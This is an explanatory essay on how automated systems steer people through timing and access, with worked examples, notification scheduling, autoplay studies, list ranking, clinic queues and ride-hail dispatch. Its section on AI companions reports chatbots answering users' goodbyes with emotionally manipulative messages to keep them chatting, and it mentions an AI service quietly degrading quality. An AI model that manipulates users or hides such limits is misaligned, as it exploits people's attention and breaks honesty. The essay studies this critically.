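# How automated systems steer people through timing and access, and why it is hard to see

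## What it means to steer people through timing and access

A gatekeeping system is an automated system that decides when, whether or in what form people get something they want. Examples include spam filters, the ranking software behind a social media feed, the dispatcher in a ride-hailing app, the phone line that puts callers in a queue and the AI assistant that reads someone's mail and passes on what looks important. Most exist because people face more than they can look at. The legal scholar Karen Yeung (2017), in *'Hypernudge'*, cites a mid-2010s figure that the average Facebook user had about 1,500 posts a day available and looked at 300. The software largely determines which 300. Étienne Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that recommendation algorithms on social media influence which communities people join, what they feel and believe, and how they behave.

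The operator of an automated system can change what people do, or what they end up with, without telling them anything untrue. It can control timing by deciding when a message, offer or service reaches a person and how long they wait for it. It can also control access by deciding which options a person gets, in what order and at what quality.

### The two levers

The simplest way to use timing is to choose when to send a message. *Email Intelligent Delivery*, a product note from the messaging software vendor OneSignal, describes a feature that learns from each user's opens and clicks and sends each email when that user is most likely to be checking their inbox. The feature doesn't change the email's wording. A system can also delay something that is ready, as when a phone saves up notifications and delivers them together in the evening. It can put people in a queue, where shortening one person's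 wait usually lengthens someone else's. And it can limit how long people have to look for something better by setting a deadline, such as a discount that expires at midnight or a trip offer that a driver has a few seconds to accept.

Economists have modelled how one party can influence another by choosing when to share information. In *Beeps* (Ely, 2017), a principal privately watches a changing situation and sends messages over time to influence an agent, who acts in each period on what she believes at that point. In *Getting the Agent to Wait* (Saeedi, Shen and Shourideh, 2024), an expert wants to maximise engagement, as an app developer might, while the agent wants an answer quickly. If both start from the same beliefs, the expert's best plan is to release information gradually when the agent is less patient, and to withhold it and then release it abruptly when the expert is less patient.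 These results are theoretical and don't come from observing a real service, but they show that delay can benefit the party that controls it.

*Visibility Allocation Systems* (Ionescu, Forsberg and colleagues, 2025) provides a formal vocabulary for access. It defines a visibility allocation system as an automated or semi-automated system that determines which data to present to a given user, and it describes two basic tools from which engineers build most of the others. A filter takes a set of alternatives and some yes-or-no tests, and returns every alternative that passes the tests the user has picked. A sort takes a set of alternatives and a function that gives each one a value, and returns them in order of value. Search combines the two. For example, it may retrieve every document that contains a word from the query, then rank those documents by estimated fit.

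The word "largest" in the definition of a filter matters. A property site that drops three of the forty flats matching a user's criteria has not filtered them out in this sense. It has withheld them. (Time has no place in the definition at all, so a result that turns up an hour late counts as the same result.)

The biggest platforms decide which items to show separately from how to rank them. Their catalogues run to hundreds of millions of items, too many for one model to score at every request, so the system first retrieves a set of candidates and then ranks only those, as Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) explain in *Agentic AI*. An item that is not retrieved is never ranked, and even a user who scrolls to the very bottom will not see it. A low rank can hide an item almost as well. Yeung notes that a person using a search engine can go through hundreds of thousands of results but is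 likely to visit only those on the first page or two.

Operators can also control access by keeping an option available but making it worse, with a blurrier video, a slower connection or a shorter answer. A silent limit is a reduction in the quality or range of a service that the operator does not tell the user about at the time. AI services can reduce quality through a fallback, which hands a request to a different, usually weaker, AI model. A fallback is generally a silent limit unless a notice on the screen tells the user about it. One real example of a hidden limit involves Claude Fable 5, an AI model from Anthropic.

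### A worked example

Suppose a software assistant that screens a jobseeker's mail has two job offers at 9:00. It forwards offer A immediately and the better offer, B, at 16:30. The jobseeker will decide at some moment between 9:00 and 17:00, with every minute equally likely, and will take the best offer seen so far. If both offers had arrived at 9:00, the jobseeker would always have taken B. With the delay, the jobseeker takes B only if the decision falls in the last 30 of the 480 minutes, which happens about 6% of the time. The assistant causes this change without saying anything false or permanently withholding either offer.

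More generally, if B arrives *d* minutes after 9:00, the jobseeker takes it with probability 1 − *d*/480. A delay until 13:00 reduces that probability to one half, and a 15-minute delay, which hardly anyone would remark on, lowers it by about 3 percentage points. This depends on how the jobseeker decides. Someone who always waits until 17:00 takes B whatever the assistant does, and someone who can back out of A the next morning loses little. Delay matters most when people choose before all the options arrive and cannot easily undo the choice.

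Limiting access could produce the same figure. If the assistant delivers both offers at 9:00 but puts B on a second page that one jobseeker in sixteen opens, B again wins in about 6% of cases.

The claim that the delay made a difference is counterfactual, because it depends on what would have happened to the same person if the system had acted differently. A jobseeker who settled on A at 11:15 would have taken the job with B, while the delay changed nothing for one who decided at 16:45. The claim also has to specify what the system would have done instead. Stuart Mills (2022), in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, refers to what a person would have done if nobody had tried to influence them, but an assistant has to pass on two offers at some time and in some order. Here the comparison is with delivering both at 9:00, which is fair only because the assistant had both by then. If B's employer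 had written at 16:29, the jobseeker would have seen exactly the same screen, but the assistant would have delayed nothing.

Steering means changing what people do or get in a consistent direction, whether or not anyone intended it. One late message is an accident, but an assistant that regularly passes on the better-paid offer last is steering, even if the only reason is that better-paid jobs come with longer contracts, which take more time to process. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* lists "avoiding steering users with an agenda" among the principles for OpenAI's models. That seems to be a narrower use of the word, since steering as defined here doesn't require an agenda.

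The direction can also depend on whose outcome we look at. If the assistant tosses a coin each day to choose which offer to hold until 16:30, B wins in about 53% of cases (the average of 6% and 100%). Over many days, no employer gains from the order of delivery itself, but jobseekers as a group still end up with the worse offer far more often than if both offers came at 9:00.

Hidden influence is steering that the person affected does not know is happening. An operator can disclose it in two ways. In policy disclosure, the operator tells people in general that a system may delay, limit or reorder things, for example in a line of the assistant's terms of service. In event disclosure, the operator tells a person that it has just happened to them: "We received this offer at 8:50 and held it until now." A jobseeker who has read only the terms knows that delays are possible but not that one is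 under way, so the influence remains hidden. Event disclosure can also come too late. A notice that arrives with B at 16:30 reaches fifteen jobseekers in sixteen after they have chosen, whereas a notice at 9:00 that a second offer is on hold would let them wait for it.

Policy disclosures also vary in how much they reveal. Yeung imagines a cafeteria with a sign at the entrance explaining that it displays the healthier food more prominently so that customers will choose it. She then drafts two notices for Facebook. The first says only that the feed's algorithm serves the company's commercial success. The second admits that it encourages users to favour the political candidates whom Facebook favours. Yeung finds the first too vague to authorise that sort of manipulation, and doubts that many people would read even the second. The cafeteria's food sits in the same place for everybody, so a customer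 who reads the sign knows what is happening at that moment, and policy disclosure tells them nearly everything that event disclosure would. A feed differs from person to person and from hour to hour, so a user who had read the second notice still wouldn't know which posts were missing on a particular morning.

A holdout group is a randomly chosen set of people whom the system leaves alone so that its effect on the others can be measured. Suppose the assistant serves 10,000 jobseekers in the position described, and the operator gives a holdout group of 1,000 both offers at 9:00. All 1,000 take B, compared with about 560 (6%) of the other 9,000. The difference of about 94 percentage points is the average effect of the delay. An audit is a test of a system's behaviour by someone other than its operator. For example, a regulator might open an account as a jobseeker, send it two test offers at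 8:55 and record when each one appears.

### Persuasion, price and announced rules

Persuasion by content changes what a person thinks of an option. If the assistant had added to offer B a remark that the firm was about to lay people off, it would have been trying to change the jobseeker's opinion of B. Delaying B works differently, because most jobseekers choose before they have seen it and so have no opinion of it to change. People can also be shown an item without being persuaded by it. *CoSimRec* (2026), a study of how coordinated content spreads through recommender systems, treats recommendation slots as scarce opportunities for attention and cautions that being shown an item does not establish endorsement, persuasion or harm. The distinction between steering by access and persuading by content is not always clear, because order and delay can also carry a message when people read a top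 position as a mark of quality or a slow reply as reluctance.

A price changes what an option costs, and the buyer normally sees it before paying. Waiting makes an option worse too, and a company that sells a faster lane has in effect put a price on its queue. The assistant's delay differs from a price because the jobseeker who takes A at 11:15 loses the difference between the two offers without ever being told the amount.

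An announced rule can impose the same delay. Suppose the assistant's first message of the day reads: "Offers above a certain salary go out at 16:30." The jobseeker can now wait, and one who waits takes B every time. Announced rules can also control access. In 2019 Google announced a redesign of the interface that extensions use in its Chrome browser. As Gamba and colleagues recount, the redesign banned no ad blocker but limited the number and complexity of the filtering rules that a blocker could use. Developers disputed how much this weakened blocking, critics contested Google's reasons, and users who minded could switch to Firefox, which kept the older interface. An announcement does not make a rule fair (Gamba and colleagues regard this one as a political decision in technical form), but it gives people something to plan around and object to.

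### Nudge, hypernudge and the algorithm as choice architect

Older terms describe some of this steering. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call the setting in which people choose "choice architecture", and whoever arranges it a choice architect. *Choice Architecture* (Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, 2014) says that many features of that setting, "noticed and unnoticed", can influence a decision. Thaler and Sunstein defined a nudge in 2008 as any aspect of choice architecture that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives, and it must be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit in front of the chocolate cake is a nudge. Ranking is often a nudge too, since the user can scroll down. Holding back offer B is not, because the jobseeker cannot choose it for seven and a half hours.

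Yeung's article, first published online in 2016, extended the idea to software. A speed hump slows every vehicle, including ambulances, whereas Google Maps bases its directions on the driver's own position and live traffic data, and promptly suggests another turn if the driver ignores one. Yeung called this kind of personal, continuously updated nudge a hypernudge; Mills later redefined the term as a system of nudges that change over time and in response to feedback. Other work since then treats the algorithm itself as the choice architect. People still set the objective and decide which parts of the arrangement the software may vary, but the algorithm selects, for each user, the arrangement with the best predicted result. A restaurant chain could run its menus this way to maximize long-term profit, and nobody at the company would need to know why a particular customer saw a particular menu.

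## How timing changes what people do

In the example of the two job offers, the effect of the delay followed from an assumption about when the jobseeker decides, but the effect on real people has to be measured. Researchers have experimented with four ways timing might change behaviour: prompting people when they are receptive, making them wait, continuing automatically unless they stop it, and appealing to them as they leave. Most of these experiments also changed something besides timing, so the size of the effect doesn't directly show how much timing contributed.

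### Prompts at a receptive moment

HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages people to walk. In a six-week trial, 44 adults chose five times of day when the app might send them an activity suggestion. At each of those times, the app randomly sent a suggestion to walk, a suggestion to take a break from sitting, or nothing. A wearable tracker recorded their steps over the next 30 minutes. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, a later analysis, reports 37 participants and says the chosen times were about two and a half hours apart. The app sent nothing when its sensors showed that a person was unavailable, such as when they were already walking.

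This design is called a micro-randomised trial. An ordinary trial randomises each person once, to get the app or not, which can show whether the app works but little about when. A micro-randomised trial randomises the same person again at every decision point, which is any moment when the system could act. With five decision points a day for 42 days, each HeartSteps participant had up to 210. The researchers could then compare what people did shortly after prompted and unprompted moments. Without randomisation, an app that sent most of its prompts at lunchtime, when people walk anyway, would look effective even if everybody ignored the prompts.

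*MRT for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021), a methods paper that uses HeartSteps as its main example, calls the quantity of interest the causal excursion effect. In simplified notation:

*β*(*s*) = E[ *Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | available, *S* = *s* ]

Here *Y*(1) is a person's step count over the next 30 minutes if the app sends a prompt at this decision point, and *Y*(0) is the same count if it doesn't. *S* describes the situation, such as the time of day, and E means the average. Nobody can observe both counts for one moment. But because the trial randomises which moments get a prompt, the average count after prompted moments estimates the first term, and the average after unprompted moments estimates the second. If the probability of a prompt never changes, the estimate is the difference between the two averages. If it varies with the situation, the analyst has to weight the observations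 to correct for that. The effect is called an "excursion" because the formula changes only one decision and leaves the earlier prompts as the trial randomised them.

In HeartSteps, a suggestion raised the step count over the next half hour by about 14%, or 35 steps on an average of 253, though this effect fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Suggestions to walk raised the count by about 24%, while suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect. The benefit shrank over the weeks.

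The 14% is the effect of a prompt at times people had picked in advance. To learn about timing itself, we would have to compare *β*(*s*) across situations, say mornings against evenings. The trial randomised prompts within each situation but could not randomise the situations, so a difference between mornings and evenings might come from being at home or at work. This may not matter for scheduling, which only requires knowing where prompts have the larger effect. The 30-minute window is a more serious limitation, because someone who walks at 12:30 after a prompt may skip the walk they would have taken at 17:00, and the trial would still record a gain. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, the protocol for a successor trial, extends the design to a full year, which is long enough to see whether people stop responding.

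### How a notification system chooses between sending and waiting

Companies face the same question with far more data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2022) describes how LinkedIn schedules notifications that can wait, such as news of a colleague's work anniversary. Every few hours, the software takes the top-ranked notification from each user's queue and either sends it or puts it back. A notification stays valid for a few hours to a few days, after which separate software sends or drops it.

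LinkedIn's older rule relied on two predictions: the probability that the user visits the site within a certain time if the system sends the notification, and the probability that they visit anyway. The system sent the notification if

[ P(visit | send) − P(visit | not send) ] / P(visit | not send) > *τ*

where *τ* is a threshold that the engineers set. Suppose *τ* is 0.1. A notification that raises an occasional user's chance of visiting from 10% to 13% has a relative effect of 0.3, so it goes out. One that raises a daily user's chance from 80% to 84% has a relative effect of only 0.05, so it waits. With *τ* at zero the system would send whenever it expected any short-term gain at all, which Yuan and colleagues expect would annoy people and reduce their visits in the long run. The rule has no way of working out the right *τ* for itself. Engineers had to try out different values on live users,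 which typically took one to three weeks.

The newer system treats scheduling as a sequential decision problem, in which each choice affects the situation that the next choice will face. It has three main parts:

- The state is what the system knows about the user at a given moment. It includes the number on the app's badge, how many notifications the user has recently received, when they last visited, and profile details such as the size of their network.
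- The action is to send the top notification or not to send it.
- The reward is a visit to the site before the next decision.

The system tries to maximise the total of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less. To do so it estimates a value *Q* for each action in each state:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[ *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) ]

The value *Q* of an action is the immediate reward *r* plus *γ* times the value of the best action *a*′ in the next state *s*′, where *γ* is a discount factor of at most 1. The system sends if sending has a higher *Q* than not sending.

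In an invented example, *γ* is 0.95, and sending a notification now would raise the chance of an immediate visit from 0.20 to 0.26. Sending would also use up the notification and some of the user's patience, so the future is worth 1.50 visits after sending and 1.58 after waiting. The total value is 0.26 + 0.95 × 1.50 = 1.685 for sending and 0.20 + 0.95 × 1.58 = 1.701 for waiting. The system therefore waits, even though sending would make a visit in the next few hours more likely.

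To train the system, LinkedIn collected a week of data from a small percentage of its users. During that week the software mostly followed the old rule but occasionally chose at random whether to send or wait, much as HeartSteps did. The random choices let the system learn what happens when it departs from the old rule, and these users were in effect taking part in a small micro-randomised trial. Learning from stored data is unreliable, though. When Yuan and colleagues trained 128 versions in a simulation, only 38 did better than the policy that generated the data.

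The version that LinkedIn tested on real users for one week did better than the old rule. Visits rose by 0.30% while notifications fell by 3.49%. The click-through rate rose by 4.53%, and users switched off 4.37% fewer notification types or sources. All four differences were statistically significant, and LinkedIn deployed the system fully. Getting more visits from fewer notifications suggests that better timing helped, but the test changed both the number of notifications and their timing, and Yuan and colleagues attribute the improvements in click-through rate and switch-offs mainly to the lower volume. Because the test compared the new system with the old rule and had no holdout group that received no notifications of this kind, the 0.30% doesn't measure how much the notifications as a whole affect how often people visit.

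The reward counts every visit equally, whether the user found a job or just cleared a notification badge. Yuan and colleagues say it could also include clicks, or a penalty when someone disables notifications. *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) puts several objectives into the reward, and *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (2025) applies a newer kind of model to the same scheduling problem. Even with more objectives, sending a notification still alters the user's later state, so such a system can learn to change its users as well as to time its messages.

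### Waiting for a result

People usually like a service less when they have to wait for it, but what they see while they wait can offset this. Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, built a simulated travel website and had 266 people search it for the same trip. Some got their results at once. The others waited 10 to 60 seconds and saw either a plain progress bar or the same bar with a changing list of the sites being searched and the fares found so far. Everyone received identical flights and prices.

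People then rated the value of the service on a seven-point scale. Ratings generally fell as the wait grew longer, but at every length, people who had watched the search rated the service higher than those who saw only the bar. The averages were 5.36 and 4.96, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation. Ratings from people who had watched the search also compared well with those from people who had not waited at all. With only about 20 people in each condition, the exact effect of any one waiting time is uncertain.

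In a second experiment, 118 people used two competing sites, one instant and one slow, and said which they would choose. When the slow site showed the search it was doing, 62% preferred it to the instant one after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% preferred it at 30 seconds and 23% at 60. Buell and Norton attribute the difference to customers' sense that the site is working for them, which makes them want to give something back.

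The wait alone did not raise the perceived value. It gave people time to watch a display of effort, which was false in the simulation because the site had nothing to search. A real website that shows its actual progress is only explaining a delay, but playing a search animation when the results are already available gives a false impression, which goes beyond controlling timing.

These experiments also provide little evidence about people who give up partway, because the participants were earning a fee or a gift certificate, and those in the second experiment chose between the sites after sitting through both. The ratings did not measure how a delay affects what people do next. Tan and Nov (2026) point out that research on waiting has mostly examined how long a wait feels, and that few studies have examined how well people perform a task afterwards.

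### Continuing unless someone stops it

When a Netflix episode ends, autoplay starts the next one after a five-second countdown unless the viewer intervenes. Critics had long argued that autoplay keeps people watching, but Schaffner and colleagues (2024) knew of no earlier attempt to measure its effect on viewers of subscription video services. In *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay*, they describe a controlled experiment with 76 Netflix users in the United States.

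Schaffner and colleagues report that turning off autoplay on Netflix significantly reduced both daily viewing and average session length. According to the University of Chicago, where Schaffner was a doctoral student, sessions were about 18 minutes shorter. The technology site Gadget Hacks reports that people with autoplay off watched 21 fewer minutes a day than the control group but opened Netflix just as often. The two figures are consistent if people averaged slightly more than one session a day.

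Gadget Hacks also reports that the gap between episodes grew by only about 24 seconds. A few pauses of that length don't add up to 18 minutes of lost viewing, so the effect must come mostly from people deciding to stop. This is good evidence that a small change at the right moment can have a large effect, but turning autoplay off both gives viewers more time to think and means the next episode no longer starts if they do nothing. A researcher could separate these two changes by leaving autoplay on and lengthening the countdown from 5 seconds to 30. Viewing would fall by nearly as much if the extra time were responsible, and would hardly change if the default were.

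The participants also knew that autoplay was off, which may have made them think harder about their viewing. Gadget Hacks describes them as moderate-to-heavy users, so people who watch an episode a week might respond less.

### Appeals at the moment of leaving

AI companion apps such as Replika offer conversation, friendship or romance with a chatbot. Users sometimes say goodbye before they log off, which signals that they are about to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, depending on the dataset, and more often in longer ones.

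They then examined how six companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. An AI model played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with each chatbot before saying goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies per app. Across five of the apps, they classed 37% of replies as emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, gave no such replies, and including it lowers the overall figure to 31%.

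To test whether these replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then told them to say goodbye. Each participant received one of six replies and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average seconds spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 15.9 | 0.23 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 97.8 | 3.60 |
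| Role-plays grabbing the user's arm | 63.3 | 1.59 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55.1 | 1.46 |
| Protests that the user is leaving so soon | 43.1 | 0.98 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 41.7 | 0.93 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The reply promising "one more thing" worked by making people curious. Anger partly explains why people sent more messages after all five, but enjoyment explained none of the increase. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote back, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. In a later experiment with 1,137 people, participants recognised the "one more thing" reply as more manipulative than a neutral one, but it made them no more inclined to stop using the app.

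The experiment varied the wording of the replies and held their timing fixed, so the differences in the table are effects of content, not timing. The abstract stresses that such messages appear "precisely when a user signals 'goodbye,'" but the neutral reply came at the same moment. A further experiment with 1,160 people varied how long they had chatted before the goodbye, and the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after 5 minutes and after 15. In both cases, the message still followed the goodbye.

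To measure the effect of timing, researchers would need to send the same message at another point in the conversation. For example, a chatbot could say that it has something to tell the user either mid-chat or just after the goodbye. The researchers could then compare the total length of these conversations with that of conversations where the chatbot sent a neutral message at the same points. Timing may well matter a great deal, since a person who isn't leaving doesn't need persuading to stay. But its effect can't be separated completely from that of wording, because some wording only makes sense at a goodbye.

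### Assistants that speak first

A companion that answers a goodbye is replying to the user, but an AI assistant that starts a conversation has to choose when to do so. Like LinkedIn's scheduler, it must decide whether to act now or wait. LinkedIn's scheduler only decides when to release an existing notification, while an assistant can also write a message to suit the moment, drawing on what the user told it the day before.

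HeartSteps, LinkedIn and the companion experiments each cover part of this, but none tests an assistant that writes its own opening message and decides when to send it, so we can't assume their results apply to one. People who tolerate a badge on an app may resent an interruption from something that talks, or they may find it harder to ignore. A micro-randomised trial could settle this by silencing the assistant at a random half of the moments when it would otherwise speak. The trial should record whether people finished what they were doing as well as whether they replied, because on replies alone an assistant that kept interrupting their work would look like a success.

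### Does timing matter as much as content?

Biswas, Gupta and Mukherjee (2026) argue in *You Are in Control of Your State* that people pass through short windows in which a modest prompt can change their behaviour, and that the same prompt has little effect at other times. They say at one point that timing accounts for as much of the variation in outcomes as content does, but shortly afterwards they call timing the larger lever.

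They support this with a curve that peaks sharply when a prompt arrives near such a window, but the curve is a drawing they label as illustrative. The paper draws on a commercial platform in India with more than 200,000 users, but they report no effect sizes from it and, citing patent applications, decline to describe how it decides what to show and when. Two of the three authors co-founded the company that runs the platform and hold shares in it. They disclose all this and present the paper as a position rather than an empirical study. They say that, in the platform's data, well-timed prompts cluster at high effects and mistimed ones at low or no effect. Since the platform controlled when each prompt was sent, that pattern could arise because it sent prompts to people who were about to act anyway.

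Experiments that varied both timing and content gave mixed results on which matters more. In Buell and Norton's first experiment, judging by the test statistics, the length of the wait explained roughly twice as much of the variation in ratings as the display did. In their second, the display clearly affected which site people chose, but whether the wait was 30 or 60 seconds did not. De Freitas and colleagues found a large effect from changing the chatbot's reply but detected none from changing the length of the earlier conversation. In HeartSteps, the type of suggestion mattered, but the study did not compare good moments with bad ones.

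This disagreement comes partly from the question itself, because the claim that timing matters more than content has no definite meaning until someone specifies which times and which messages. Timing will look decisive if the comparison is between a prompt at noon and one at three in the morning, or if the messages have nearly identical wording.

Biswas and colleagues themselves propose a suitable test, a micro-randomised trial that varies timing and content independently. At each decision point, inside or outside the supposed windows, the system would choose at random whether to send a prompt and which one. The timing effect would be the average difference between sending the same prompt inside and outside a window. The content effect would be the average difference between two prompts when both are sent inside a window or both outside. If a walking prompt added 60 steps inside a window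 and 20 outside, and a stretching prompt added 10 inside and none outside, the timing effect would be 25 steps (the average of 40 and 10) and the content effect 35 (the average of 50 and 20).

The researchers would have to define the windows before seeing the results. Otherwise they could call any moment when a prompt happened to work a window, and the claim would be true by definition. They would also need to test the range of times and messages a real service might plausibly choose, and publish their rule for identifying windows so that people with no stake in the platform could repeat the trial.

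## How access changes what people get

The timing experiments mostly varied when something reached people, whereas controlling access changes their options. A gatekeeping system can change options by ordering a list, placing people in a queue, choosing who receives which offer, and varying the quality of its service.

### Order in a list

Researchers who study search engines have a simple model of how order affects choice, usually called the examination hypothesis or the position model. *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) credits it to earlier work by Richardson. In words:

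P(choose the item) = P(look at its place) × P(choose the item once seen)

Suppose an item's place alone determines how many visitors look at it, and 20% of those who see it choose it wherever it appears. In a place that 60% of visitors look at, 12% of visitors choose it (0.60 × 0.20). In a place that 15% look at, only 3% do. Moving the item from the first place to the second means that 900 fewer people out of 10,000 choose it, although nobody thinks any worse of it. Higher quality can't easily make up for a bad place. A rival that 40% of viewers choose would get 6% of visitors in the lower place, half of what the weaker item gets in the higher one.

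A platform can measure this effect by randomly moving the same item between places. From the fall from 12% to 3%, it can work out that the higher place gets four times as many looks, even without knowing that the shares of people who look are 60% and 15%. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) describes the usual convention, which gives one place a value of 1 and expresses the others relative to it. If the higher place here is set to 1, the lower place scores 0.25.

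The model assumes that the chance of looking at a place in the list doesn't depend on what is in it or near it. The cascade model instead assumes that people read from the top and stop at the first item they choose. If 20% of visitors choose the top item, the other 80% go on to the second, and if 20% of those choose it, it gets 16% of all visitors. If the platform puts a more appealing item on top and half the visitors choose that, the second item's share drops to 10%, even though its place hasn't changed.

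AI shopping agents also depart from the position model, because a product's slot can affect how they treat it once they have seen it. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that buy things for a user in simulated online shops. One experiment moved a single inferior product from its normal position to a sponsored slot near the top of the results. The agents visited the product in 45 of 60 runs before the move and in all 60 after it, and purchases rose from 0 to 48. If the slot had affected only whether the agents looked, purchases would have stayed near zero, because none of the 45 earlier visits led to one. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of a high position from that of sponsored status.

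Order matters more as the list gets longer. In a version of the shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, set to reason at length, found the best product in 90% of runs when the shop was neutral. When Li and colleagues switched on eight kinds of steering together, including ranking that favoured other products, the model never found the best product in 50 runs, because it stopped on the first page every time and bought something acceptable. When they tested each kind of steering separately on a smaller catalogue, with the model at a low reasoning setting, biased ranking cut its success rate from 100% to 75%, and a sponsored slot cut it to 63%.

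Some weaker models choose almost entirely by list order. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, gave 28 AI models 3,600 choices between real New York hotels and repeated each choice with the order changed. Five models, among them Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, chose the earlier-listed hotel 88% to 100% of the time, whatever its price or quality. The other 23 responded to what the hotels offered. A booking site could therefore determine nearly everything the five models bought by sorting its list. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, point out that averages can hide this effect. If two products each appear first half the time, an agent that always takes the first will choose each of them 50% of the time, which looks like indifference.

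### Place in a queue

A place in a queue determines how long someone waits, so it involves timing as well as access. Medical clinics, for example, often overbook, putting two patients in one slot in case one doesn't come. Many use software to predict who will miss an appointment, and put those patients in the overbooked slots or just after them.

Overbooking the patients most likely to miss appointments helps the clinic by keeping total waiting and the doctor's overtime down. Suppose two patients share a 10:00 slot and each appointment lasts 20 minutes. If each has a 10% chance of not coming, both turn up 81% of the time, and one has to wait. If each has a 40% chance of not coming, both turn up only 36% of the time. But a patient from the riskier pair who does come has a 60% chance of finding the other one there and, if they are equally likely to go first, waits 6 minutes on average. A patient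 with a slot to herself waits only if earlier appointments overrun.

Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, studied scheduling at a large specialty clinic where Black patients had a higher predicted risk of missing appointments. They found that state-of-the-art scheduling methods made the Black patients in their data wait about 30% longer than the others. This could happen without being a goal of the software, because it minimised a weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the provider's idle time and overtime, and the schedule with the lowest total put more of the waiting on Black patients.

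Their correction has the software minimise the waiting time of the racial group expected to wait longest, rather than the waiting time of all patients. Shifting delays onto one group then no longer improves the result, because that group's wait becomes the figure to be reduced. In tests on simulated and real data, this removed the racial gap and was about as efficient as the standard method. Samorani and colleagues also tried methods that ignored race, but none was both fair and efficient. A clinic that cannot record or use patients' race would therefore struggle to apply the version that worked.

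The 30% figure comes from one clinic's data. *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, more broadly describes a wait that Black patients can face at doctors' offices and other healthcare facilities. The study supports the narrower claim that this kind of scheduling will produce a gap wherever predicted no-show rates differ between groups. The size of the gap would vary from clinic to clinic.

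### Which worker sees which job

In ride-hailing and food delivery, an algorithm does the work of a human dispatcher. When a request comes in, the platform finds available workers nearby and scores the possible matches, often by how long each worker would take to arrive. It then offers the job to one of them, who usually has a few seconds to accept. If that worker declines or doesn't respond in time, the platform offers the job to someone else.

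The simplest rule gives each job to the nearest driver, but a platform can often reduce passengers' total wait by holding requests for a few seconds and matching several at once. Suppose Ana is 2 minutes from a £30 airport trip and 4 minutes from an £8 station trip, while Ben is 5 minutes from the airport trip and 12 from the station trip. If the airport request arrives first, the nearest-driver rule gives it to Ana and leaves Ben the station trip, for a total wait of 14 minutes. If the platform matches both requests together, Ana gets the station trip and Ben gets the airport trip, for a total of 9. Ana then earns £22 less than she would have under the nearest-driver rule because of where Ben happened to be, but she sees only the £8 offer.

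Over a day, such differences might cancel out, or they might accumulate for drivers who tend to work in certain places. Bokányi and Hannák (2019), in *Ride-share matching algorithms generate income inequality*, studied this in a simulated city, varying its layout, the distribution of taxis and passengers, and the drivers' strategies. They measured how unequal drivers' incomes became when the algorithm maximised the company's profit, then built fairness into the matching and examined how much revenue the company would give up. A fairness rule might, for example, send the next well-paid trip to whichever nearby driver has earned least that day.

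A simulation shows that matching alone can produce unequal incomes, but it doesn't show how much of the inequality on a real platform comes from matching. *Fair and Efficient Ridesharing* (2024) cites studies that found notable income gaps between drivers who worked for similar lengths of time. Some of that difference may come from where and when the drivers chose to work. To separate the effect of matching from the effect of those choices, a researcher needs to follow individual drivers and, ideally, see the jobs that went to others nearby.

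Public data often don't allow even the first of these. Chicago's public trip records, for instance, don't link trips to drivers. *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers Earning and Work Patterns* (2025) uses an algorithm to assemble the anonymous trips into plausible working days. It identifies groups of drivers with different work patterns and earnings, but the working days are reconstructions, which is one reason other researchers have turned to drivers' own data.

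### When AI agents receive the offers

The order in which offers arrive can also decide who wins a sale. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Magentic Marketplace*, using a simulated market they built at Microsoft. AI agents represent customers, and others represent restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent searches for businesses and messages them. The businesses reply with proposals that list items and prices, and the customer's agent pays for one.

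The researchers invented all the customers and businesses, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses in a market. Each customer wanted one to three items, such as a plate of flautas, and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. A purchase was worth twice the average price of the items, minus what the agent paid, if it had everything the customer wanted, and nothing otherwise. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and several smaller open models. The researchers ran every experiment five times.

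Agents chose the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues summarise this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding quickly, but the advantage was only 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 bought from contractors, because it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

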